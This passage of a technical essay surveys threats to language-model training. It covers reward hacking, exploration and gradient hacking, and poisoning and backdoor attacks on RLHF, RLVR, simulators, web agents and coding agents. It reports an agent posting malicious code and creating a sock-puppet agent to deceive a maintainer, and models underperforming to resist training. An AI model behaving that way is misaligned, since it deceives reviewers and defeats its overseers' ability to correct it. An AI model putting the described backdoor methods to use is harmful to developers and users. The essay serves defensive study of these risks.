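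For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a key from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack.

Common Criteria excludes weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms from its scoring, so applying it to HAWK is only an analogy, but the points show the size of the change. An evaluator might have assumed that finding such a weakness would take an expert more than six months, which scores 19 points for time and 6 for expertise, a total of 25. Sixty hours scores 1 point and a proficient researcher 3. Treating $100,000 worth of AI as specialised equipment adds 4, for a total of 8, or 11 if the researcher counts as an expert. HAWK itself did not change, but the attack's rating fell from Beyond High to Basic or Enhanced-Basic.

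Ratings could become outdated even before AI. SIKE, another candidate for a post-quantum standard, turned out late in its review to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. AI is likely to make this happen more often. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in a set of cryptographic tests released the same month, each of five models broke between six and twelve full-strength schemes.

Checking an AI's work can still take a long time. Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. But this delay protects a system only when an attack takes too much computation to run. The HAWK attack could be run from start to finish, which made it much easier to check. The voter can test an attack even more simply, by waiting for next week's model and asking it a question.

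In the assistant's case, AI would help the engineer more than the voter. Suppose it cut the engineer's three weeks to one and let a proficient engineer do an expert's work. The engineer's score, which was 10 points after discounting the job's advantages, would fall to 4, the same as the voter's original score. Under the new payment rule, the voter would still need 17 points, because AI can't shorten the month involved. Points that come from a rule the developer enforces should therefore last longer than points that come from the attacker's lack of skill, though AI might also help someone find a way round the rule.

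The actor categories will become outdated in the same way. RAND says its scores describe what was feasible at the time and could change substantially. Banerjee and Aarne expect AI tools to give many moderately skilled attackers abilities that used to require a state's resources. A definition based on the number of experts in an operation becomes harder to apply when one person can direct a team of AI agents.

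### The certifiers' reply

Certifiers already accept that ratings expire, and they respond by rating again. ENISA expects to revise its tables "from time to time" as computing power grows and tools become cheaper and easier to obtain. Once the certification body judges that a new kind of attack is established, evaluators stop giving points for the time and skill needed to develop it. Under Common Criteria, evaluators of a new product built around a certified component should re-examine old weaknesses if new technology has clearly made them easier to exploit.

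The points have hardly changed. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020), an earlier version of the smartcard rules, gives the same points for time and expertise as the 2025 version. An unchanged table can still reflect faster attacks, because an attack that takes a week scores lower than one that takes six months. But the evaluator has to notice that an attack has become faster and decide whether AI counts as time, expertise or equipment. In May 2026 O'Donoghue listed AI agents as a "new topic" in the rating of software attacks.

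Re-rating works best when attacks improve slowly compared with the life of a certificate. ENISA estimates that issuers normally replace a generation of cards after three to five years, and that testing a new chip takes about three months of one person's work. These intervals are too long for an assistant that changes every week. Its developer could keep the scores for parts that stay the same, such as the voting rules, and repeat the attacks on the parts that change. The developer should also date each score and record which AI model the evaluators used, so that a customer can tell whether attackers now have a better one.

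## Whether the model in training counts as an attacker

The voter, the contractor and the engineer all interfere with training from outside the model. But the assistant supplies the responses that voters and the AI critic score, and training makes high-scoring responses more common. If the critic gives high scores to confident nonsense, the assistant will produce more of it, even if nobody attacks the training.

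Alignment researchers disagree about whether to treat the model in training as an attacker. Some say that training finds flaws in a reward just as an attacker would, so developers should plan for an opponent. Others say that no opponent exists and that imagining one leads to bad predictions. Developers can also leave intent aside and measure how hard training optimizes the reward.

### The case for planning as if against an opponent

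According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. In regressional Goodhart, the measure is the true goal plus noise, so the highest-scoring responses score well partly because of the noise. In extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches a region where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are usually better and go on rewarding length in answers that are already too long. In causal Goodhart, someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal, like a teacher who improves a class's results by changing the grades.

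In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with different goals breaks the relationship between a measure and the goal it stands for. The agent may know which measure the other side will use and exploit it, or may respond to an incentive. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the second case with the possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. By this definition, exploiting a flaw found by trial and error in training is adversarial only if the policy has a goal of its own, and otherwise it is one of the other kinds of Goodhart effect.

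A broader argument treats the policy as an attacker even if it has no hostile goals. Developers rely on assumptions, such as that a checker accepts only correct programs. If an assumption is false, a better learner is more likely to discover that, so the developer would be safer with a worse learner. Wanting the other side to be less capable is typical of a contest, even if the other side means no harm. The biologist Michael Wade saw something similar when he selected groups of insects for low numbers of adults. Some groups became less fertile, but others became more cannibalistic. The problem is worst when the learner is better than its grader. If a superhuman programmer writes code with a vulnerability that no reviewer can see, the code gets full marks and training reinforces whatever produced it.

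Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, said in lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), part of his reasoning is that training rewards high scores rather than real help, and that models are learning to game the grading. His example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code on GitHub during a safety evaluation, then created a second agent to pose as a user and persuade the maintainer that the code was reasonable. The agent treated a human reviewer as an obstacle, but the incident shows how a trained model behaved in an evaluation, not that it had tampered with its own training.

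### Training is not "thinking back"

The alignment researcher Quintin Pope thinks the comparison with an attacker is misleading. Attackers study a defence and change their plans, but the mathematical principles behind training don't respond to the developer, or, in Pope's phrase, are not "thinking back". Pope adds that researchers have made great progress against gaming, mostly by starting from large pretrained models. With enough pretraining, the language model RoBERTa generalized from a small fine-tuning set by linguistic rules instead of shortcuts. Someone who pictured training as an opponent might have expected a better learner to find more shortcuts.

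Pope accepts that a misaligned model would reason against its developers, and that they should then reason as security engineers do. Pope's critics accept that training itself is neutral. The two sides disagree about what share of the possible combinations of reward and data would produce a misaligned model. The critics think most would, and that a developer therefore has to look for flaws in the reward before training on it. Neither side has measured this share.

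### KL divergence as a budget

A developer can limit how far training moves the model without settling this dispute. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence between the trained policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

For each response the trained policy gives, the formula takes the logarithm of how many times more probable that response has become, then averages the results. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the starting policy gives two answers equally often and the trained one always gives the first, the divergence is $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. If the trained policy always gives an answer that used to appear once in a thousand responses, the divergence is 6.9 nats.

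Best-of-$n$ sampling is the simplest way to spend such a budget. The developer draws $n$ responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose every response is rare and no two have the same reward. Rank them from 0 to 1 by reward, so that a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of $n$ draws then has density $nu^{n-1}$ at rank $u$, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives

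$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This comes to about 1.84 nats for $n = 16$ and 5.91 for $n = 1{,}000$. Researchers long used the formula as if it were exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that it is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely responses, the true divergence is at most 0.69 nats, however large $n$ is.

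A KL budget resembles a cryptographer's limit in that it covers every policy within a certain distance, however the policy got there. But it allows more than one might expect. Suppose the reward has a flaw that only one response in a million exploits. The table compares how often best-of-$n$ could produce that response with the highest frequency any policy with the same KL budget could reach.

| Budget | With best-of-$n$ | With any policy within the budget |
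|---|---|---|
| 1.84 nats ($n = 16$) | 16 in a million | 17% |
| 5.91 nats ($n = 1{,}000$) | 1 in 1,000 | 48% |

Developers usually average the divergence over prompts, which weakens the limit further. Making a one-in-a-million response certain produces a divergence of 13.8 nats on the affected prompts. If one prompt in a thousand is affected, the average rises by only 0.014 nats, so a KL budget is a poor defence against a backdoor.

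### How much optimization a reward model can take

The standard experiment on overspending the budget is Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so the team let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which the team used to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and watched the gold score. At first both scores rose. Later the proxy score went on rising while the gold score fell, which is called over-optimization. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-$n$ followed

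$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve and used far more KL to reach the same proxy score, so a limit in nats for one method doesn't carry over to another. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. In theory, refreshing the reward model helps more. If a developer covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, the predicted gain under the reinforcement learning formula is $\beta d \log k$. This favours weekly retraining, provided the new labels are given honestly.

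Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mostly to extremal Goodhart, where responses move outside the range on which the reward model learned. Random, well-behaved errors in the proxy couldn't explain the fall alone, because a higher proxy score would still mean a higher gold score on average, just by less than the proxy suggests. Gold scores for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, whereas a larger opponent would presumably be better at exploiting the proxy. But Gao and colleagues say their models were too weak for adversarial strategies, and warn that their laws might not hold for stronger ones.

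The pattern also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on comparisons.

Gao and colleagues couldn't say precisely how the safe budget depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a rule. With a budget of $K$ nats and $M$ comparisons, the improvement in true reward is at most roughly

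$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is how much quality varies between responses, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The budget should therefore be about $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks over-optimization. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the recommended budget by only 2.3 nats. A developer with 1,000 relevant comparisons would need a trillion to double the possible improvement. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the square-root-of-log rule accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

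Aouad and colleagues assume that labelling errors are random. An attacker who chose which labels to falsify could make a smaller budget unsafe, and the rule doesn't indicate how much smaller. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that over-optimizing a proxy may be merely useless or actively harmful, depending on how often the proxy makes extreme errors. For example, a checker makes an extreme error if it gives full marks to an empty program.

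### Reward hacking in recent models

Reward hacking happens when training raises the reward a model receives while its performance on the real objective falls. Many researchers also use the term for a finished model that exploits a flaw in a task's scoring. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) cites a June 2025 study in which the evaluation group METR reported reward hacking in leading models.

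Most studies infer hacking from later tests, because nobody knows the true reward for each response. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this problem by using tasks for which a program can compute the true reward exactly. It damages one stage of the reward at a time and trains 4-billion-parameter models on the result. Training with one over-lenient checker led to a lower true reward than training on the exact reward in every repeated run, and the difference was statistically significant in most of them. Models exploited a second lenient checker even more.

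*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that the effect of training depends heavily on the model's starting behaviour. In each of three runs, the checker initially accepted two-thirds of responses, but the starting share of hacks differed. When it was 50 per cent, acceptance rose and correctness fell throughout the recorded period. At 30 per cent, correctness began to fall only later. At 10 per cent, both rose. These differences can be explained without reference to the policy's intentions.

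Hacking in frontier models is harder to interpret. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) finds that models sometimes reach correct answers to hard science questions by shortcuts, such as guessing an answer and then checking it. It conjectures that reinforcement learning encourages these shortcuts, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a derivation and giving up gets none, but it didn't test this by training a model. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants known flaws in command-line tasks so researchers can count exactly how often a model exploits them.

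A tighter KL budget would reduce hacking, but *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that it can also stop the model from learning. The paper's method instead limits the direction of training. It runs a few steps on clean examples, records which way the weights move, and confines later updates to similar directions. This delayed hacking substantially. Limiting the direction also makes sense because a small, well-aimed change can do a lot within a KL budget.

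### A policy's knowledge, access and budget

The parts of an attacker model can describe a policy too, with some changes.

| Part | What to state for a policy | The weekly-trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The score that training raises, and any other goal for which there is evidence | Votes, the critic's grades and task rewards |
| Knowledge | What its prompts, files and tools reveal, and what it learned about training from earlier data | The task instructions and public writing about RLHF, but not its own weights |
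| Access | What its outputs can change | The responses that others judge, and files in the contractor's environments |
| Budget | Samples, updates and distance from the starting policy | For example, 16 responses to each of 100,000 prompts a week |

When voters provide the feedback, the policy controls only its responses, but it may control more in the contractor's environments. For instance, if it can edit the tests that grade its program, it has access to part of the reward channel.

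A policy that knows nothing about a checker can still learn to exploit it, because each update uses the checker's scores. The policy only has to produce an exploiting response occasionally by chance. In the table's example, the assistant produces 1.6 million responses a week. If one response in a million exploits a flaw, the chance of at least one such response in the first week is 80 per cent, and training then makes them more common. Hiding the checker's code from the policy therefore helps less than hiding it from a person, but it may still matter if the policy can reason about what the checker would accept.

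### Models that might resist training

A policy with goals of its own might try to influence how training changes it. Researchers have discussed exploration hacking and gradient hacking as two ways it could do this.

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines exploration hacking as a model strategically changing what it tries during reinforcement learning to influence the result. If a model never gives its best answers, training can't strengthen them. In GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt, a group of responses with identical rewards provides no signal. A KL budget doesn't prevent this, because a model that resists change stays close to where it started.

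Exploration hacking requires five abilities, each of which depends on the earlier ones. The model must recognize that it is in training, be inclined to think strategically about this, work out an effective plan, act on it consistently, and keep doing so as training changes its weights.

Jang and colleagues tested the last ability by training models to underperform. One model with 14 billion parameters normally passed about 65 per cent of the tests on a coding benchmark, but only about 20 per cent when a trigger was present. Reinforcement learning did not restore its performance with the trigger, but fine-tuning on examples of good answers did so within about 100 steps, because fine-tuning doesn't rely on the model to explore. In another coding experiment, a model that had only been told to underperform recovered within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while one trained to underperform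 resisted for more than 500. These experiments show that resistance is possible, but the models resisted because researchers had trained them to.

The same team also audited frontier models without training them to resist. When a prompt told the models only that they were in training, exploration hacking was rare. In a second test, 12 models could find information about their training in files. A judge model classified 23.3 per cent of trials as exploration hacking when the files contained full information, and 17.9 per cent when they contained the least. Many models reasoned about the training but didn't underperform, and Jang and colleagues conclude that current models lack the inclination more than the ability. The 17.9 per cent rate makes that conclusion less reassuring, but the audit didn't update any model's weights, so it can't show that a model would have kept resisting during training.

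Earlier experiments had suggested that training gradually reduces a model's resistance to it. A model that hides an ability loses reward each time, so every update makes the hiding less likely. *How a Model Can Earn Full Reward and Still Resist Training* (2026), a podcast episode, discusses a June 2026 paper reporting a model that avoided this problem. If a model earns full reward while resisting, the reward does not favor removing the resistance.

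Gradient hacking is more speculative. The term comes from *Gradient hacking*, a 2019 post by Evan Hubinger, who used it for a deceptive model that purposely behaves so that gradient descent changes it in a particular way. In Hubinger's example, the model checks whether its goal has changed and, if so, fails badly at its task. Any small change to the goal would then make performance worse, so gradient descent does not change the goal. Hubinger argues that gradient descent would push toward removing the check only if the check were causing failures.

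A model would need unusual abilities to arrange this. *Scheming AIs* (2023), by Joseph Carlsmith, notes that a model may have no access to its own weights. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) says gradient hacking is highly unlikely until models can carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, and adds that researchers have barely studied what it requires.

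Evidence that any model has gradient hacked is very weak. *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?*, a February 2026 post, suggests that this model became unusually well aligned by influencing its own training, but its data or reward might also explain its values. A month later, *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* still described convincing evidence as lacking. A commenter on it thinks most gradient hacking in reinforcement learning would really be exploration hacking. In supervised training the examples are fixed, so a model can't choose what it learns from, and researchers dispute whether gradient hacking is possible there.

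### What would settle the dispute

Each view predicts something different, so experiments could help to decide between them.

| Observation | View it would support |
|---|---|
| Search pressure and the starting share of hacks predict how much hacking occurs, whatever the model knows about its training | Measure the budget and leave intent out |
| A model gives up reward it could earn, to protect a goal or an ability | Treat the model as an attacker |
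| With the same flawed reward, more capable pretrained models hack less | Pope's view that an opponent is the wrong picture |

The budget view currently has the best support, because it explains the over-optimization curves and the effect of the starting share of hacks. It is weakest at accounting for what the model knows. To test this, a developer could train two copies of a model with the same flawed reward and tell only one of them how the training works. If the informed copy hacked more, or learned less, after allowing for differences in what the two had sampled, the budget alone would not explain the result. Jang and colleagues' audit gives some reason to expect a difference, since underperformance became more common as models received more information and encouragement.

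The clearest sign that a model is an opponent would be that it deliberately turns down reward without being specially trained to, because ordinary search doesn't do this. Researchers would first have to rule out a failure to explore, for example by showing that the model gives the better answer when it believes it is not in training.

Testing Pope's view requires comparing models of different capability trained on the same flawed reward. Gao and colleagues' two policies over-optimized about equally, which supports neither Pope nor the critics. Both policies were also very small by current standards.

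*Alvin Anestrand's Shortform* proposes a simple test for gradient hacking. Researchers would ask a model to do well on its training tasks only while thinking about something unrelated, such as bread, and check afterwards whether it thinks about bread more often. If it did, that would show that the model can influence its own training when asked, but not that it would do so unasked.

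## How much knowledge and access an attack needs

Practitioners complain that researchers give attackers access that no outsider would have. For human attackers, published experiments can already settle part of this dispute. Several teams have tested whether attacks on training need that access by taking it away, mostly on small models, and most of the attacks still worked to some extent.

This section lists the attacks roughly in order of increasing access, from a member of the public to the people who run the training. The attackers' knowledge doesn't increase in the same order. For example, a labeller in one study knows the whole dataset but can do very little, while the owner of a simulator can do a great deal without knowing what task the victim is training for.

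### A user with prompts and votes

The voter in *LLM Hypnosis*, who sees only the model's replies, has to get the model to give a false answer before rewarding it. The best prompts produce the false answer about half the time, because training can do little to strengthen an answer that the model always gives. To achieve this, the researchers asked the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one. GPT-5 gave the false statement 43 per cent of the time, and two open models with 7 billion parameters gave it 47 and 68 per cent of the time.

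The team then trained one of the small models, Zephyr-7B, on 2,000 pieces of feedback, 200 of them from the attacker. The false statement described an invented animal called a wag. Before the attack, the model picked the false description 5 per cent of the time in a two-way multiple-choice test. Afterwards it did so 51 per cent of the time, or 65 per cent if the attacker had also put the target question in each prompt. When the attacker could write the training examples directly, the rate was 97 per cent.

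On this test, losing the power to write responses reduced the attack's effect by about a third. On a more realistic test, in which the researchers simply asked what a wag was, it removed nearly all of the effect. The attacker with write access still succeeded 93 per cent of the time, but the voter failed at every setting up to 5,000 pieces of feedback. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the voter succeeded 16 per cent of the time.

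Insecure code was easier to plant, perhaps because the model could already write it. After the attack, 60 per cent of its answers to open-ended coding tasks switched off a security check on web connections. The training method also mattered. Most of the experiments used KTO, which learns from individual upvotes or downvotes. With DPO, the paper reports a multiple-choice figure of only 11 per cent but calls the effect comparable.

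The weakest assumption is that the votes reach training unfiltered. A request to choose at random between two statements looks odd, and a developer could search for such prompts. The researchers used open models and couldn't evaluate the safeguards of commercial services.

### A labeller who can only rank answers

Some earlier attacks on preference data let the attacker insert trigger words into the prompts, which labellers can't normally do. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) restricts the attacker to reversing rankings. The attacker's goal is to make the model's answers longer, so that they take more computation to generate, without making them noticeably less safe. The attack, RankPoison, starts with pairs in which the honest label ranks the shorter answer higher. It keeps the pairs whose answers get nearly equal scores from a clean reward model, then reverses the labels on those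 with the greatest difference in length.

The attack on LLaMA-7B reversed 5 per cent of the labels. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens, and the share of harmful answers rose from 7.4 to 9.9 per cent. In a backdoor version of the attack, the trigger was a question beginning with "How". The poisoned model gave longer answers than the clean one to 70 per cent of such questions and to 54 per cent of the others, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

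This attacker has little access but a lot of knowledge. To choose the best pairs, the attacker needs the whole dataset of about 330,000 comparisons and a reward model trained on honest labels. A person who manages the data fits this description better than a person paid to label it.

Wang and colleagues also tested a baseline attack that doesn't use this knowledge. It reverses the labels on randomly chosen pairs in which the shorter answer won, which any labeller can recognize on the screen. Answers grew to 74 tokens, about half the gain from RankPoison, and the share of harmful answers rose to 13.7 per cent, which a developer would be more likely to notice. The extra knowledge therefore made the attack stronger and less conspicuous, but the attack didn't depend on it. A labeller without the reward model could also guess which pairs are close calls. The baseline still assumes that the attacker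 controls 5 per cent of all labels, far more than one person would normally handle in a dataset of that size.

### People who supply problems, simulators and web pages

Training with an automatic checker still depends on people to supply the problems, even though nobody can bribe a program that compares a model's answer with the correct one. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies a contributor who adds about 200 items to a training set of 8,000 to 13,000 without tampering with the checker.

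Each poisoned item combines a harmful request with an ordinary problem, arranged so that a model that refuses the request stops before reaching the problem and earns no marks. If the model complies and then solves the problem, the checker correctly gives it full marks because the answer is right. Training therefore reinforces compliance when the trigger, a distinctive pattern in the item, is present.

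The attack targeted five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, trained on mathematics, science or code. With the trigger, the poisoned models gave harmful responses 61 to 76 per cent of the time, compared with 11 to 26 per cent for models trained on clean data alone. Without the trigger, they were about as safe as the clean ones. The attacker didn't know which model the developer was training and chose the items by testing them on Llama 3 models. The items worked nearly as well on Qwen and Mistral models.

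This attack relies on nobody reading the problems. A harmful request in the middle of a mathematics exercise is conspicuous, and the filters developers already use on chat data would have a good chance of finding it. The contractor who supplies task environments to the weekly-trained assistant might be able to hide more, because an environment is a program and harder to read than an exercise.

Earlier backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning let the attacker see the rewards, change them, or both. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead considers an attacker who controls the simulator but doesn't know the task and can neither see nor change the rewards. Many robotics simulators never handle rewards, because they only receive an action and return the next state, and the developer's own code computes the reward.

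Their attack, Daze, occasionally adds a trigger to what the agent observes. If the agent then takes the attacker's target action, the simulator carries on as though the agent had acted normally. If the agent does anything else, the simulator ignores its choices for a while and carries out random actions instead. Let $V_\pi(s)$ be the total future reward that the policy $\pi$ can expect from state $s$, and $Q_\pi(s,a)$ the total it can expect after taking action $a$ there. Taking the target action pays better whenever

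$$V_\pi(s) > \mathbb{E}_{a'\ \text{random}}\big[Q_\pi(s,a')\big]$$

so whenever acting normally beats acting at random. That is true of nearly every task anyone would want to train an agent for. The developer's honest reward does the rest, because it gives low scores to agents that spend time acting at random. Rathbun and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the best policy in the altered simulator takes the target action whenever the trigger appears.

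In experiments on simulated robots and Atari games, Daze did as well as or better than attacks that had access to the rewards. It also worked on a real wheeled robot, which accelerated into a collision when the trigger appeared. The attack may not carry over to language models, which the experiments didn't include. A robot's developer may not notice that the simulator carried out a different movement from the one the agent chose, but random substitutions would be easier to see in a coding agent's transcript, which records each command and its result.

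An attacker who controls only a web page has even less access to the training process. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to plant a backdoor in an agent that uses tools or browses the web. In the first, the attacker directly supplies training traces, which are records of what an agent saw and did. In the second, the attacker publishes a base model that already contains the backdoor, and the developer fine-tunes it on clean data. The third, which is new, is to poison the web environment. Developers often train a small agent on traces from a stronger "teacher" agent that browses the web. The attacker hides a trigger and an instruction in a page, the teacher follows the instruction, and the developer collects the resulting trace as a good training example.

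In all three scenarios the attacker knows the agent's public interface (what it can observe and which actions it can take), but not the weights or the details of the training run. The attacks targeted Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Boisvert and colleagues report that a small number of poisoned traces made an agent leak confidential user data with over 80 per cent success. Four models designed to detect unsafe behaviour and one method of inspecting the weights failed to stop the attacks.

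The attack on the web environment needs a teacher that obeys instructions it finds on a page, and teachers may get better at ignoring them. It also needs the teacher to come across the attacker's pages often enough. The experiments set that rate at 5 per cent of traces on one benchmark and 2.3 per cent on the other, so they don't measure how many websites an attacker would have to control to reach it.

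### Machines, data order and the training platform

An attacker in the optimization channel can plant a backdoor without changing the examples or scores. When several organizations train a model together, they may split its layers among their machines, and each machine passes its results to the next. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) considers an attacker who runs one of the middle stages and controls neither the dataset nor the rest of the model. When a trigger word was present, the attacker's backdoor cut the share of aligned responses from 80 to 6 per cent. After further safety training, it still worked in 60 per cent of cases.

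Participants can also share whole models or sample responses. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that when participants average their models, a backdoor can spread to honest participants who never trained on poisoned data. If the backdoor makes the model refuse requests, the model may just look cautious. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) studies GRPO training in which participants exchange responses and some send poisoned ones. The defences stopped up to 100 per cent of most attacks. The exception was an attack that wastes participants' time with very long responses, though a limit on response length can reduce its effect.

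All three papers assume that strangers may join the training. A company that trains on its own machines has no such participants, but an employee or supplier who compromised a machine might gain similar access.

Changing the order of honest data sounds harmless. Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, showed that it can stop a model from learning or even plant a backdoor. Training usually takes a small batch of examples at a time and moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error on that batch:

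$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(B_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the weights at step $t$, $B_t$ the batch, $L$ the error, and $\eta$ the step size. A batch may push the weights in an odd direction, but with random batches these deviations tend to cancel. An attacker who picks the batches can prevent that, and can look for clean examples whose combined gradient resembles that of a poisoned example. The model then learns much as if it had seen the poisoned example. The attacker estimates the gradients on a substitute model, so the attack doesn't require access to the victim's weights.

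The cryptographic signatures that Raff and colleagues recommend for training examples would not reveal this attack, since every example is genuine, but a signed record of the examples' order would. The attacked models were for standard image and text benchmarks, not assistants. The attacker also needed continuing control of the software that feeds data to training, and someone with that much access could often carry out a simpler attack.

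The same is true of an attacker who runs the whole service. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) describes a hypothetical platform that trains models on its customers' preference data. The platform uses a classifier to find comparisons on a chosen topic, here hate speech, and reverses some or all of them before training the reward model. Reversing every comparison it found lowered one small reward model's accuracy from 65.7 to 59.1 per cent and another's from 66.7 to 63.4 per cent. Entezami and Naseh report that the corrupted reward could steer the language model towards the behaviour the customer wanted to remove.

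The operator can see and change everything, so label flipping uses only a fraction of its access. The experiment therefore provides evidence about how stealthy the attack is, but not about the minimum access an attack needs. A customer would have to notice a drop of 3 to 7 percentage points in the accuracy of a reward model that wasn't very accurate to begin with. However, the customer has the original labels and could train a reward model elsewhere, then compare the two on the topics that matter most.

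### Coding agents from a public download

An attacker who publishes a model has full control over its training but none over its use after release. Microsoft's security researchers warned about this kind of attacker in a November 2026 post, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code on the user's computer. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a related study from Northeastern University and Microsoft that shares three authors with the post, gives the experimental detail. It considers an attacker who fine-tunes an open model, publishes it as an improvement, and can't choose who downloads it or what software they run it in.

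In one attack, a trigger in a file or a search result makes the model issue a command that the coding tool carries out, such as one to delete the user's files. The attacker has to know how common coding tools present information to a model. Anyone can learn this easily by running such a tool with their own model and reading everything the tool sends. The attack succeeded up to 96.2 per cent of the time in tests with two open models and three coding tools.

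Fine-tuning on poisoned examples alone made the models worse at coding, which might have deterred users. The attacker therefore added a short stage of reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks, which restored the models' coding ability without removing the backdoor. Some of the poisoned models then scored higher than the clean baseline, so a user who chooses a model by its benchmark scores might well pick one of them.

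The attack barely worked unless the poisoned examples taught the model to mention the trigger in its written reasoning before acting. A defender who read that reasoning, or had another model read it, might therefore catch the attack. The attack also requires users to let the agent run commands with little supervision, as many already do.

### When honest training strengthens a backdoor

Syros and colleagues' attacker carried out the second training stage deliberately, but the developer may do it for the attacker. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) poisoned only the supervised fine-tuning of two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, to teach them to consult an outside service that the attacker controls. After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded between 0 and 0.2 per cent of the time. After reinforcement learning with data, a reward function and training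 code that the attacker had not tampered with, it succeeded 40 to 98 per cent of the time on inputs like those in training, and 13 to 30 per cent of the time on held-out ones.

The service gives correct answers, so a model that consults it earns more reward than one that works alone. How far this can go is easiest to see in a simplified case where training can change only $p$, the share of responses that consult the service. Let $p_0$ be the share before reinforcement learning and $\Delta$ the average extra reward for consulting it. The usual objective, with its KL penalty of strength $\beta$, is then highest when

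$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\;e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

Suppose the model solves half its tasks alone and the service solves all of them, so that $\Delta = 0.5$, and let $\beta = 0.05$. The odds of consulting the service then rise by a factor of about 22,000, and a consultation rate of 0.2 per cent becomes 98 per cent. A real model also gets better at solving the tasks itself, which reduces the service's advantage. A KL budget would be little help either, since the whole rise uses only about 6 nats on the affected prompts.

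The service can also influence the model through the content of its answers. Zhang found that these answers could instil biases, such as a preference for a brand, that remained after release even when the model made no calls to the service. Detection was poor, as the language models that Zhang used as auditors had a precision of 4.5 per cent, or about 21 false alarms for every correct one.

The attacker still needs some access to the reinforcement learning stage. The attacker's service must be running during that stage, the model must be able to reach it, and the service must have the answers. A developer could break this loop by letting models in training contact only an approved list of services. An attacker model for that stage would miss this attack if it covered only the stage's data, reward and code.

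Other work suggests that honest training can reveal or strengthen a backdoor. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) describes earlier research on models whose harmful behaviour stays hidden at release and appears only after a customer's harmless fine-tuning. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) found a feedback loop in a method where a student model learns from a teacher's reactions to the student's own responses. Once the student learns a planted tendency to refuse, it refuses more often, so more of its training concerns refusals, which strengthens the tendency. With too little poison, the loop doesn't start within the available training time.

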